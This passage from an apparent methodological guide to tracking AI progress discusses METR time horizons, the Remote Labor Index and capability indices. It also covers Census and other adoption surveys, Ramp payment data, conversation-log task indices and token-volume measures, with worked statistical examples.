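None of these models had changed, so this is a series break. METR handled it well. It re-estimated 14 models with the new tasks, kept both sets of results public, and ran several models on both its old and new test software. The change of software made relatively little difference, though two of the five models METR compared on the original tasks did significantly better with the old software. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but only because METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models.

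In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested METR's method by allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast the horizon grows than of how long it is.

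Even the growth rate depends on where a model is on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for models. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. By METR's revised figures, the best models passed through this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a horizon of an hour. Some of the rapid growth in those years may therefore be a property of the scale.

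### When METR ran short of long tasks

The tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and models were about to become too capable to be measured with them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, writes that in January she had guessed the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

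In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the same time, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The top of the 95% interval is 6.5 times the bottom. That is 2.7 doublings, or almost a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. The estimate therefore could not show whether Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.6.

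METR has responded by using more kinds of evidence. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on a speedrun-style task of training a small language model as quickly as possible, together with a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. It judged the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential evidence from inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Such assessments may be more accurate than any public score, but outsiders cannot repeat them or turn them into a time series.

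Public measurement resumed in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents METR's evaluations of skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added open-ended tasks that call for judgement and tasks far longer than the old ones. The exponential trend continued for some abilities. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

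This update is another series break for a tracker. Many of the new task lengths are estimates, because few people can be paid to spend weeks on a test. Judgement tasks are also not marked automatically. The sensible course is to start a new series in November 2026, keep the old one up to 16 hours, and compare growth rates only within each series.

### A test closer to paid work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, unlike much paid work. The Remote Labor Index uses about 240 real freelance projects, from product design to video animation. People judge whether each AI agent's result is at least as good as the one a human professional delivered. In October 2025, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic,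 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The formula used earlier for ARC-AGI-3 gives a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points at 41.3%, so sampling noise does not explain the lead over the other two models. A client would find this score easier to interpret than an ECI value, because each success is a piece of work that somebody once paid for. The score is still not a forecast of job losses, because the projects come with a complete brief, while freelancers also have to find clients and agree with them on what they want.

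The index is already due for a successor. On the S-shaped curve, the move from 2.5% to 41.3% is a gain of 3.3 in ln(score/(1 − score)), or about 0.26 a month. At that rate, the best score would pass 80% in six or seven months, around early summer 2027. A trend based on two points is fragile, but the projected time is close to the lead time suggested above.

### One number or several

Some researchers doubt that a single number can describe ability. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy but do little better than guessing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A single scale can't represent this difference, because the group ranked higher would be expected to do better on both tests.

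Models also differ in what they are good at. Ho and colleagues compared models' actual scores with those their one-number method predicted. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. After accounting for general capability, the main remaining pattern is one Epoch AI has nicknamed "Claudiness". The most likely explanation is that developers choose to train for different strengths.

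A version of the index with four axes appeared in late summer 2026. It gives every model and every group of human test-takers separate scores for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. It predicts scores left out of the fitting considerably better than a single axis does. The best models score above every human group on scientific knowledge, but experts still score higher than the models on abstract puzzles. The ordinary ECI cannot show this difference because it has only one axis.

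The extra detail requires more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score. Without added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, repeated runs of the same analysis produced different axes. Even with these assumptions, four runs in ten placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecast dates by years. No current leading model has been scored on the tests used for the question-answering axis.

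The single number predicts most scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, Ho and colleagues found an average R² of 0.71, so the method explained 71% of the variation in scores. For those with more than 40 results, the figure was 0.81. Their capability estimates also tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizons, with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.62 for a typical single benchmark.

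These figures make the single number look somewhat better than it is, because they pool models from several years, and almost any measure of general ability will separate a 2023 model from a 2025 one. Among models released in the same month, general capability varies much less and specialisation matters more. One number is therefore adequate for following the frontier over time, but a poor guide to which current model writes the best code. For comparisons within a field, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It includes a model in an index only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

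To say that progress has sped up, one needs a scale on which every step is the same size, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale, because every measure captures something related to capability rather than capability itself. Adding more axes would not solve this problem. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate.

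This is manageable if a tracker specifies what its speeds refer to. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, fourteen points a year would mean a doubling about every 130 days, compared with METR's figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The two scales define difficulty differently but give speeds of the same order, which supports the direction and rough pace of progress. They do not agree closely enough to show whether the speed has changed modestly.

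### Which layer each measure belongs to

| Measure | Layer | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| A single unsaturated benchmark | Monthly signal | To notice jumps, with the test setup held fixed |
| ECI | Quarterly change series | To follow the general pace, taking all values from one vintage |
| METR's time horizon | Annual baseline | To check growth over a year or more, within one version of the tasks |
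| Remote Labor Index | Annual baseline | To fix the share of real projects that AI can complete |

The time horizon is the hardest indicator to assign to a layer. METR publishes it more than once a year, but with confidence intervals as wide as those of spring 2026, comparisons over less than a year would mostly reflect noise. If the longer tasks narrow the intervals, the time horizon could move to the quarterly layer.

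None of these measures changes on a regular schedule, because there is nothing new to test until a developer releases a model. In the September data from Epoch AI, 13 reasoning models set a new ECI record between September 2024 and June 2026. The gaps between records ranged from 16 to 104 days and averaged 53. Nine of the 20 full months in that period had no new record, but every full quarter had at least one. A monthly ECI chart would therefore have flat stretches that could easily be mistaken for a slowdown.

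Evaluators also add delays. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate each model and skips some. By mid-August 2026, it had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

The tracker should record the best result available on a fixed date, such as the last day of each quarter. Each entry should include the dates when the developer released the model, the evaluator tested it and the score appeared. If there is no new score, the tracker can carry the old one forward, but it should mark the entry as "not measured" so that nobody mistakes it for a quarter without progress.

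## Surveys of firms and workers

AI adoption should be easier to track than AI capability, because statisticians can survey firms and workers on a fixed timetable, while developers decide when there is a new model to test. This depends on the survey questions staying the same, but the US Census Bureau has changed the AI question in its main business survey twice within a year.

### How the Census survey works

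The fortnightly Census survey is called the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A* (2025) sets out the routine:

1. Each year the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses. They can be in any industry except farming, but they must have employees and receipts of at least $1,000.
2. It divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 businesses each.
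3. It invites one panel to fill in a short online questionnaire.
4. Two weeks later it moves on to the next panel. Each panel's turn comes round every 12 weeks, so a business gets four or five invitations before the year ends.
5. It weights the answers and publishes new results every two weeks.

Businesses do not have to reply, and the Bureau does not pay them. About 20,000 of the 200,000 in a panel reply. Weighting can correct for differences the Bureau can see, such as too few replies from one industry, but it cannot correct for a link between using AI and being willing to answer. Suppose a quarter of firms use AI, and 12% of them reply compared with 10% of the others. Measured adoption would then be nearly 29%. If those reply rates held while true adoption rose by ten points, the measured rise would be about 11 points, so this kind of bias distorts the level much more than the trend.

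The speed has another drawback. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* says that statisticians do not edit the responses. In other surveys, editing means checking for answers that contradict each other or make no sense.

### Core questions, supplements and the annual survey

The Bureau asks a set of core questions every two weeks. These take ten minutes or less to answer and include two questions on current and expected AI use.

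The Bureau occasionally adds a supplement on one topic, which takes about ten more minutes to complete. Each supplement runs for one 12-week cycle, so every panel receives it once. Supplements covered AI in the winter of 2023–24, working from home a year later, and AI again from November 2025. The second AI supplement covered 15 business functions, from human resources to research, as well as staff training and why some firms do not use AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The results came out in the spring, months after the core figures for the same weeks.

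In two supplements two years apart, the Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 94.6% answered "no change" the first time and 95.7% the second. These figures don't show whether the share dipped and recovered during the 21 months in which the Bureau did not ask.

The Annual Business Survey is separate and mandatory, so it should be less vulnerable to the reply problem. Jarmin's *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics* lists it among the Census surveys with AI questions. It could serve as an annual baseline, but its results arrive late. The Census Bureau planned to release the 2022 results in autumn 2024, almost two years after the period they describe. With that delay and annual releases, the newest figure would be nearly three years old just before the next release. At the 2026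 pace, the share of firms using AI would have risen by more than 20 percentage points in that time.

For a US tracker, it is therefore better to take the yearly level from BTOS, averaged over a full 12-week cycle to include all six panels. A later comparison with the annual survey can show whether voluntary replies biased the BTOS figure.

In September 2026 the Bureau proposed moving three AI questions into the core, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a training company's summary of the Federal Register notice. The questions cover the use of generative AI, AI's effect on the total number of employees and, in a newly written question, its effect on new employees. The Bureau is also exploring ways to publish supplement data more often than once a year, though less often than every two weeks.

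Only businesses that use AI would see the three questions. That keeps the questionnaire short, but it leaves roughly 5,000 respondents per release, and the makeup of that group will change as AI spreads. Suppose 20% of firms use AI and 10% of those report cutting jobs. Later, 30% use AI and 8% of those report cutting jobs. The share among AI users has fallen, but the share among all firms has risen from 2% to 2.4%. Anyone who follows these questions should record both shares.

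### The new question of November 2025

Until October 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services". It deliberately kept the question narrow to count AI that played a real part in the business and leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. A bakery should have answered yes if it used AI to plan its baking, but not if it used AI only to write advertisements.

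On 17 November the Bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", a change it announced on 3 December. This change caused the jump from about 10% to 17%. The Bureau treats the new answers as a separate series, and the federal government shutdown that autumn left a gap of some weeks between the old and new series.

The Bureau broadened its approach because policymakers and researchers wanted to know how generative AI was spreading, and because firms use it in many departments. It also suspected that workers were using AI informally more than businesses were using it formally, and wanted to measure the difference. The Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025) describes two rounds of cognitive testing before the new supplement went out, a method in which interviewers ask people how they understood a draft question and how they arrived at an answer. This can show,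 for example, that a respondent whose firm uses AI for its accounts doesn't know whether to count that as production.

Critics of the change can point out that it broke a two-year data series while adoption was growing quickly. The Bureau lists consistency among its criteria for choosing questions, and in May 2025 it still described the core AI questions as unchanged. Even if the old question understated the level of adoption, it could have shown whether growth sped up that winter. No single multiplier can make the old and new figures comparable, since Allen found that the new wording raised the measured rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing.

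On balance, the Bureau was right to change the question. The St. Louis Fed notes that several early papers took the low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms. Keeping the old wording would have prolonged that mistake. But instead of switching every business at once, the Bureau could have given each wording to a random half of respondents for one cycle and measured the jump to within about half a percentage point.

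### The "Super Intelligence" wording of October 2026

The second change was to official terminology rather than measurement. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI. The official meaning is therefore the same, but business owners filling in a questionnaire are unlikely to know that.

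Since 19 October the Bureau has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison quotes the old and new questions in full. The examples in brackets also changed, from general ones such as machine learning and voice recognition in the November 2025 question to practical ones, including generative tools for marketing and coding. The unfamiliar name might discourage people from answering yes, and the familiar examples might encourage them, but nobody can separate the two effects because the name and examples changed at the same time.

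The share of businesses answering yes has barely moved since the name changed. Kent Applied gives 24.6% for the last release under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% for the first two under the new one. A better comparison is between each panel's answers and its own previous ones, since the first businesses to see the new name had last answered 12 weeks earlier. That panel's rate rose by 2.4 points over the 12 weeks, and the next panel's rose by 2.6. In the four releases before the change, the 12-week rise ranged from 2.1 to 3.2 points.

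The share of businesses that do not know whether they use AI did rise, from 10–11% at the end of 2025 to 13.9%, according to International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). No one has established a link between the rise and the new name, according to the article. Some businesses that would have answered no may now say they are unsure, which would leave the headline rate unchanged.

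A tracker should store the "yes", "no" and "do not know" shares separately, because many businesses answer "do not know". A quarter answer yes and about 14% are unsure, so the true rate among respondents could be between 25% and 39%.

### Why 18%, 41%, 54% and 78% can all be right

Late in 2025, three respected American surveys gave four very different figures for AI adoption. Allen set them side by side.

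| Figure | Survey | Who answers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | BTOS | A representative of the business | Firms that used any AI in the last two weeks |
| 41% | Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs |
| 54% | Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firms use large language models |
| 78% | Survey of Business Uncertainty | Senior executives | Workers whose firms use any AI |

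The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey every quarter. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs the Survey of Business Uncertainty and had asked these AI questions only once by the end of 2025.

Adoption rates for the same place on the same day can differ depending on what is counted. For example, a town might have nine firms with ten employees each and one with 110, for a total of 200 workers. If the large firm and one small firm use AI, and half of the workers at those two firms use it themselves, then 20% of firms use AI, 60% of workers are employed at a firm that uses it, and 30% of workers use it.

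A firm-weighted AI adoption rate counts a corner shop and a national chain equally, while an employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its staff. The choice matters because firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* cites a Census working paper that puts AI adoption at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment.

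Because that comparison uses the same survey and the same question, it shows the effect of weighting, which is 14 points, less than a quarter of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%. Weighting alone therefore leaves most of that gap unexplained, though Allen may be right that differences in samples and units are the most important source of variation across the surveys as a group. Even among firms with 250 or more employees, only 37% told the Census Bureau in May 2026 that they used AI.

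Much of the rest probably comes from who answers and what they count as AI use. A senior executive may know about projects that the person completing a Census form has never heard of. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Allen suggests that Census respondents may count only substantial use. Finding out how much each factor matters would require asking both kinds of respondent the same question at the same firms.

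**Technology.** The drop from 78% to 54% is easier to interpret because both figures come from the same survey. About 24% of workers are at firms that use some form of AI but no large language models. AI includes older methods, such as software that flags suspicious card payments, and many firms used these long before chatbots.

**Unit.** The 41% of workers is lower than the 54%, as one would expect, because a firm can use a language model without every employee using it, but the gap is surprisingly small. If every worker who uses generative AI were at a firm that reported using language models, about three-quarters of the staff at those firms would have to be users. That share is high enough to suggest that some users work at firms whose executives answered no. Allen doubts that such unrecorded use is still a major cause of the differences between surveys.

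None of these figures measures how much people use AI. A firm where a few managers occasionally use it to summarise a document counts the same as one that has rebuilt its work around it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but the average was only 1.5 hours a week.

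The right figure depends on the decision. An agency designing help for small businesses needs the 18% figure, and one planning training for employees needs the 41% figure. Allen recommends using the 78% figure as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools at work.

### The European survey and a prediction that failed

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of firms in 32 countries. Firms see a list of eight AI technologies, including speech recognition and text generation, and say whether they use any of them for any purpose. The survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees.

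It also records what firms use AI for. Among AI-using firms in the EU, 35% use it for marketing and sales, 31% for organising business processes, 23% for accounting and about 21% for production. The total number of AI-using firms is therefore nearly five times the number that would be counted if firms were asked only about production. The average ratio across European countries is also about five.

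The St. Louis Fed used this relationship to predict what a broader question would find in the United States. About 7% of American firms used AI in production in early 2025, which implied that 34% used it for any purpose. When the Census Bureau broadened its question that November, 17% of firms reported using AI. The share using it in production had reached 10% by then, and the same method would have predicted 45%.

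The St. Louis Fed's researchers think the list of technologies may explain the gap. A manager who sees "speech recognition" on a list may remember the software that transcribes meetings, but may not think of it when asked about AI in general. The two Census supplements support this view, since their more detailed questions produced higher adoption estimates than the core question did. The exclusion of very small firms does not explain the gap, because leaving them out of the American data makes little difference.

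Alternatively, the prediction itself may have been too high. American firms may have understood "producing goods or services" more broadly than European firms understood the production option on their form. For a consultancy, writing a client's report with AI is producing a service. If many American firms reasoned that way, they were already reporting much of the AI use that the new question was meant to add, and the European ratio of five did not apply. The rise by a factor of only 1.7 when the wording changed is consistent with this explanation too. The Bureau could test both explanations by showing the European list to some BTOS respondents.

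Until someone does, a tracker should not compare the American and European levels directly. Europe appears ahead in surveys of firms, but the United States appears ahead in surveys of workers. Within Europe, the survey's broad coverage makes it a good annual baseline, as long as the list of technologies stays the same.

### Current readings

*How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) provides a recent figure for workers. The table combines it with the Census readings from Kent Applied and Willison, and with Allen's earlier worker figures.

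| Measure | Latest reading | Earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| BTOS, all firms | 25.0% (fortnight to 1 November 2026) | 17.3% (fortnight to 16 November 2025) |
| BTOS, firms with 250 or more employees | 40.7% (12-week average to 4 October 2026) | About 30% (early 2026) |
| BTOS, firms with 5–9 employees, the lowest group | 21.1% (12-week average to 4 October 2026) | – |
| Gallup, workers who use AI at least a few times a year | 53% (third quarter of 2026) | – |
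| Gallup, workers who use AI daily | 16% (third quarter of 2026) | 8% (mid-2025) |
| Real-Time Population Survey, any generative AI use at work | 40.7% (November 2025) | 31.0% (November 2024) |
| Real-Time Population Survey, daily use at work | 12% (November 2025) | 9.1% (November 2024) |

Daily use roughly doubled in Gallup's figures in just over a year, which is more informative than a rise of a few points in occasional use. Among firms with one to four employees, 23.3% use AI, slightly more than in the next two size groups. The population survey's figures are a year older than the others, so the gap between its 41% and Gallup's 53% reflects a year of growth as well as a difference in definition.

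### When surveys disagree about the direction

Conflicting levels are manageable once the definitions are clear. Conflicting directions are more serious, as in 2026, when the survey series by Hartley and colleagues showed generative AI use at work falling while Gallup's and the Real-Time Population Survey showed it rising. An analyst who meets such a conflict can work through these steps:

1. **Put the figures on the same base.** Hartley and colleagues found that 33% of workers who use generative AI did so daily in December 2025, while the population survey had found 12% a month earlier. But the 12% is a share of all workers. Dividing it by the 40.7% who used generative AI at all gives 29%, so a nearly threefold difference shrinks to four points.
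2. **Compare the same months.** The relevant dates are those of the interviews, since publication can come much later. A fall between December and March does not contradict a rise over the whole year.
3. **Look for a series break.** A new question, a new list of examples, a different supplier of respondents or a change in weighting can each turn a rise into a fall.
4. **Test the difference between the two changes.** Suppose one survey shows a fall of two points with a standard error of 2, and another a rise of four points with a standard error of 1.5. The changes differ by six points, and the standard error of that difference is √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5. Noise alone is therefore an unlikely reason for the disagreement. The fall itself, however, is only one standard error from zero, so the first survey is weak evidence that use fell at all.
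5. **Look inside the totals.** If use fell among the same kinds of workers for whom the other survey shows a rise, the method is the likely culprit. If it fell in only one age group or industry, that group may have changed its habits, or the survey may have reached different people within it.
6. **Find evidence with different weaknesses.** Another online survey of workers may share the faults of the first, whereas a survey of firms or a record of payments will have different ones.
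7. **Write down a verdict and a date to revisit it.** The verdict can be "rising", "falling" or "unresolved". Averaging a rise and a fall would produce a flat line that neither survey supports.

In the 2026 case, the evidence favours a rise in workers' use of AI. Gallup and the population survey use separate samples of workers, and the Census figures for firms climbed through most of the year. The Census figures are indirect support, because more firms can adopt AI while the average worker uses it less. The tracker should still record the fall that Hartley and colleagues found as unexplained. Workers may, for instance, have stopped thinking of the AI built into their office software as generative AI, in which case other surveys could soon show the same decline.

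Some decisions cannot wait until the conflict between surveys is resolved. For each of these, the tracker's owner should name one primary survey while the series still agree. Otherwise people will cite whichever survey supports their view on whether AI use is rising.

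## Using companies' own usage and spending data

Survey answers depend on what managers remember and how they read the questions. Payment processors and AI developers have records of what their customers did, which researchers can use to study questions that surveys can't answer. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) examines when American businesses use AI tokens, the chunks of text by which developers measure and bill for use. Token use stays level through the working week and falls sharply at weekends, as company card spending does. If agents working round the clock accounted for much of this use, it would be higher at weekends. But people may still start agents on weekday mornings and leave them to work alone for hours, which this test would miss.

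Private records are also more detailed. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, customer support accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department, up from 0.8% in June. Speed is a smaller advantage than people often assume, because the Census Bureau publishes its survey results within days of collecting the answers.

The drawbacks of company data are that the population it covers is unknown, a provider can change its definitions whenever its products change, and outsiders usually see only the totals the provider chooses to release.

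### Business payments

The Ramp AI Index covers more than 85,000 American businesses that use Ramp's corporate cards or bill-payment software. Ramp counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product or service. Software identifies these payments from the seller's name and the items on receipts and bills. In October 2026, 56.8% of the firms paid for AI, up one percentage point from September. Kharazian published the figure on 11 November.

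Besides free tools, the index misses AI that employees use for work through personal accounts and AI bundled with other products. In December 2025, 4.3% of the firms paid Google for AI. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) says this figure probably understates the use of Google's AI, because many firms get its Gemini models with their office software. If another developer bundled its model this way, its customers could drop out of the index while using AI more than before.

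Payments don't confirm use either, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) treats financial returns as another separate question. A firm that buys a year's subscription in January may make no payment in February, so an analyst also needs to know how Ramp handles annual contracts.

Sampling noise is a minor problem with this many firms. The formula for the minimum detectable change gives less than half a percentage point, and the true figure is lower because most firms appear in both months. A single month can still mislead. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported no growth in November 2025, but in December adoption rose 1.6 points, the largest monthly rise since April.

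Ramp's measured rate of AI adoption can change simply because its mix of customers changes. Ramp's *Winter 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) drew on about 50,000 firms, far fewer than the index covers now. If half of 50,000 firms pay for AI and 35,000 new customers then join, 60% of whom pay, measured adoption rises from 50% to 54.1% although no firm has changed its habits. If a rival card company won over Ramp's technology start-ups, measured adoption would fall, again without any firm changing its habits. Comparing only the firms present in both months would solve this, but only Ramp has the records to do it.

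In May 2026, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reported Ramp's figures for April. Ramp then revised its method to capture more of what large companies spend on Anthropic and OpenAI. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* gave May's figures and the change since April, so readers can work out April's figures under the new method.

| Share of firms paying, April 2026 | As first published | Under the revised method |
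|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Anthropic | 34.4% | 38.5% |

In the revised figures, OpenAI was still ahead in April, and Anthropic overtook it a month later than the headlines had suggested. Anyone who compared OpenAI's old April figure with its new May figure would have seen a rise of seven points, when its share had fallen by 0.1 points.

In the same update, Ramp moved its focus from adoption to spending per employee, arguing that the share of businesses using AI was fast approaching 100%, although the share in its own panel was far lower. Spending is still worth tracking, but it is extremely uneven. In October the median paying firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200.

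Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined business revenue, and that these firms are mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In a panel of 85,000 businesses, 1% is about 850 firms. A fall in venture funding could therefore reduce total spending even while the typical firm was using AI more. The adoption rate and median spending are better measures of how widely AI has spread than total spending.

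### Reweighting the panel

Ramp's customers are larger than the typical American firm, and larger firms are more likely to pay for AI. An analyst can correct for this by calculating adoption separately for each size of firm, then combining the results in the proportions found in the whole economy.

The table uses Ramp's adoption rates for September 2026, when the overall rate was 55.9%. The panel shares are assumptions chosen to reproduce that rate. The national shares are also approximate, because Ramp sorts firms by both revenue and number of employees.

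| Size of firm | Share paying for AI | Assumed share of panel | Assumed share of US firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 65.7% | 10% | 1% |
| Medium | 62.5% | 35% | 10% |
| Small | 50.0% | 55% | 89% |

The reweighted rate is 0.01 × 65.7 + 0.10 × 62.5 + 0.89 × 50.0, or 51.4%. Each small firm now counts as 1.6 firms and each large one as only a tenth of a firm. The unequal weights add some noise, with a design effect of about 1.5, but this hardly matters in such a large panel.

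Correcting for firm size removes only 4.5 points of the roughly 30-point gap between Ramp's figure and the Census Bureau's.

Reweighting probably can't correct most of the rest, because it assumes that small firms on Ramp resemble other small firms. A business that chooses expense-management software may well be keener on technology than one that doesn't. Suppose 2% of small firms use Ramp and half of those pay for AI, compared with 20% of the others. The true rate among small firms is then 20.6%, but the reweighted panel still gives 50%.

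Weighting by industry as well would help a little, because adoption in Ramp's panel ranges from 33% in accommodation and food to 80% in information. But the same problem would remain within each industry, and the estimate would still miss free or bundled use that Ramp never recorded.

### Conversation logs

Payments show that a firm bought AI but not what its staff did with it. AI developers can learn this from their chat logs, which they usually compare with O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and their tasks.

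*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI sorted conversations by type of work. For the first edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, in 2025, Anthropic grouped O\*NET tasks into a tree, and a language model worked down its branches to find the task that matched each chat. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT used the broader O\*NET level of 332 "intermediate work activities". Broad categories make sorting easier, but they often cannot distinguish one occupation's work from another's.

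Both companies protect users' privacy by having software read the transcripts. For the January 2026 edition of the index, Claude answered set questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). Its answers produced five new measures: the skills of the user and the AI, the complexity of the task, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, education or personal.

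The questions change from one edition to the next. In September 2025, Anthropic added data on countries and American states, along with a usage index that divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. Singapore scored 4.6 and India 0.27. The index would stay the same if use doubled everywhere, so it shows where Claude use is concentrated but not how fast total use is growing.

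The January edition measured both how often people asked Claude to do tasks and how well it did them. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a person longer, and used the success rates to estimate how much of each occupation Claude could perform. But Claude judged its own success, so if a newer version marks more strictly, measured success could fall even as the work improves.

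The index appears every few months rather than on fixed dates. The January 2026 edition described conversations from November 2025, just before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, so customers were already using a newer model when the edition came out.

The developer's decisions can also change the mix of chats. Suppose a log holds a million chats about coding and a million about everything else. The developer then launches a separate coding program, and half the coding chats move there. Coding falls from 50% of the log to 33%, even though people are writing just as much code with AI. A price rise that drives away students, or a rival's popular new writing tool, would also change the shares.

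Anthropic reports chats on Claude.ai separately from traffic through its API, the interface that lets other companies' software call its models. This helps because most API traffic comes from businesses. Anyone tracking AI progress should store the two sets of data separately and check whether work has moved from one to the other before concluding that a task has become less common.

### An index without proprietary logs

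Outsiders cannot check these results, because the developers keep the chats. The Open Source Economic Index, from June 2026, is an attempt to do without them. Somerstep and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their chats. They sorted them in four steps:

1. They kept the unique English chats, about 1.67 million.
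2. A language model picked out those related to work, which left 789,768, or 47%. OpenAI's study had found a similar proportion for June 2024.
3. The model summarised each request, and a search tool found the three O\*NET tasks closest to it in meaning.
4. Another model discarded the tasks that did not really match. About 85% of the work-related chats kept at least one.

The results broadly matched the developers' own findings. People used AI disproportionately for computing, business, finance and the arts, and surprisingly little for legal work. But the arts ranked first in the open index, while computing ranked first in Anthropic's. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use across at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in Anthropic's first study, though the two used different thresholds because WildChat is a smaller dataset.

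Those differences could come from the users, the models or the sorting method, which is rough. Somerstep and colleagues checked whether tasks that their search tool treated as similar were also close together in O\*NET's hierarchy, and found a correlation of only 0.25. They regard this as a good result, and it is higher than the 0.20 for the tool Anthropic used, but it gives little reason to trust fine distinctions between tasks.

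WildChat is also too old to show current use, since its chats used models ranging from GPT-3.5 to o3-mini. But when a developer changes its sorting model, it could run the old and new versions on WildChat. Since the chats are the same, any difference in the results must come from the sorting.

### Token counts and routed traffic

Token counts measure how much customers use AI, rather than how many customers use it. Ramp publishes weekly counts from firms that use its software to manage their AI bills, but warns that these firms do not represent all the AI spending on its platform. In the four weeks to 23 October 2026, token volume rose by 37.1% but spending rose by only 8.9%.

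Spending grew by 8.9% while token volume grew by 37.1%, so the average price per token fell by 21% (1.089 / 1.371 ≈ 0.79). Growth therefore looks much faster when measured by volume than by spending. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) attributes the downward pressure on spending partly to the arrival of cheaper models.

Neither figure measures the amount of work done. When tokens get cheaper, a firm may let a model read a whole folder instead of one file to answer the same question. A new model may also reason for longer before it replies. If it uses three times as many tokens per answer, volume triples even if customers ask for the same things. A model that uses fewer tokens per answer reduces volume in the same way.

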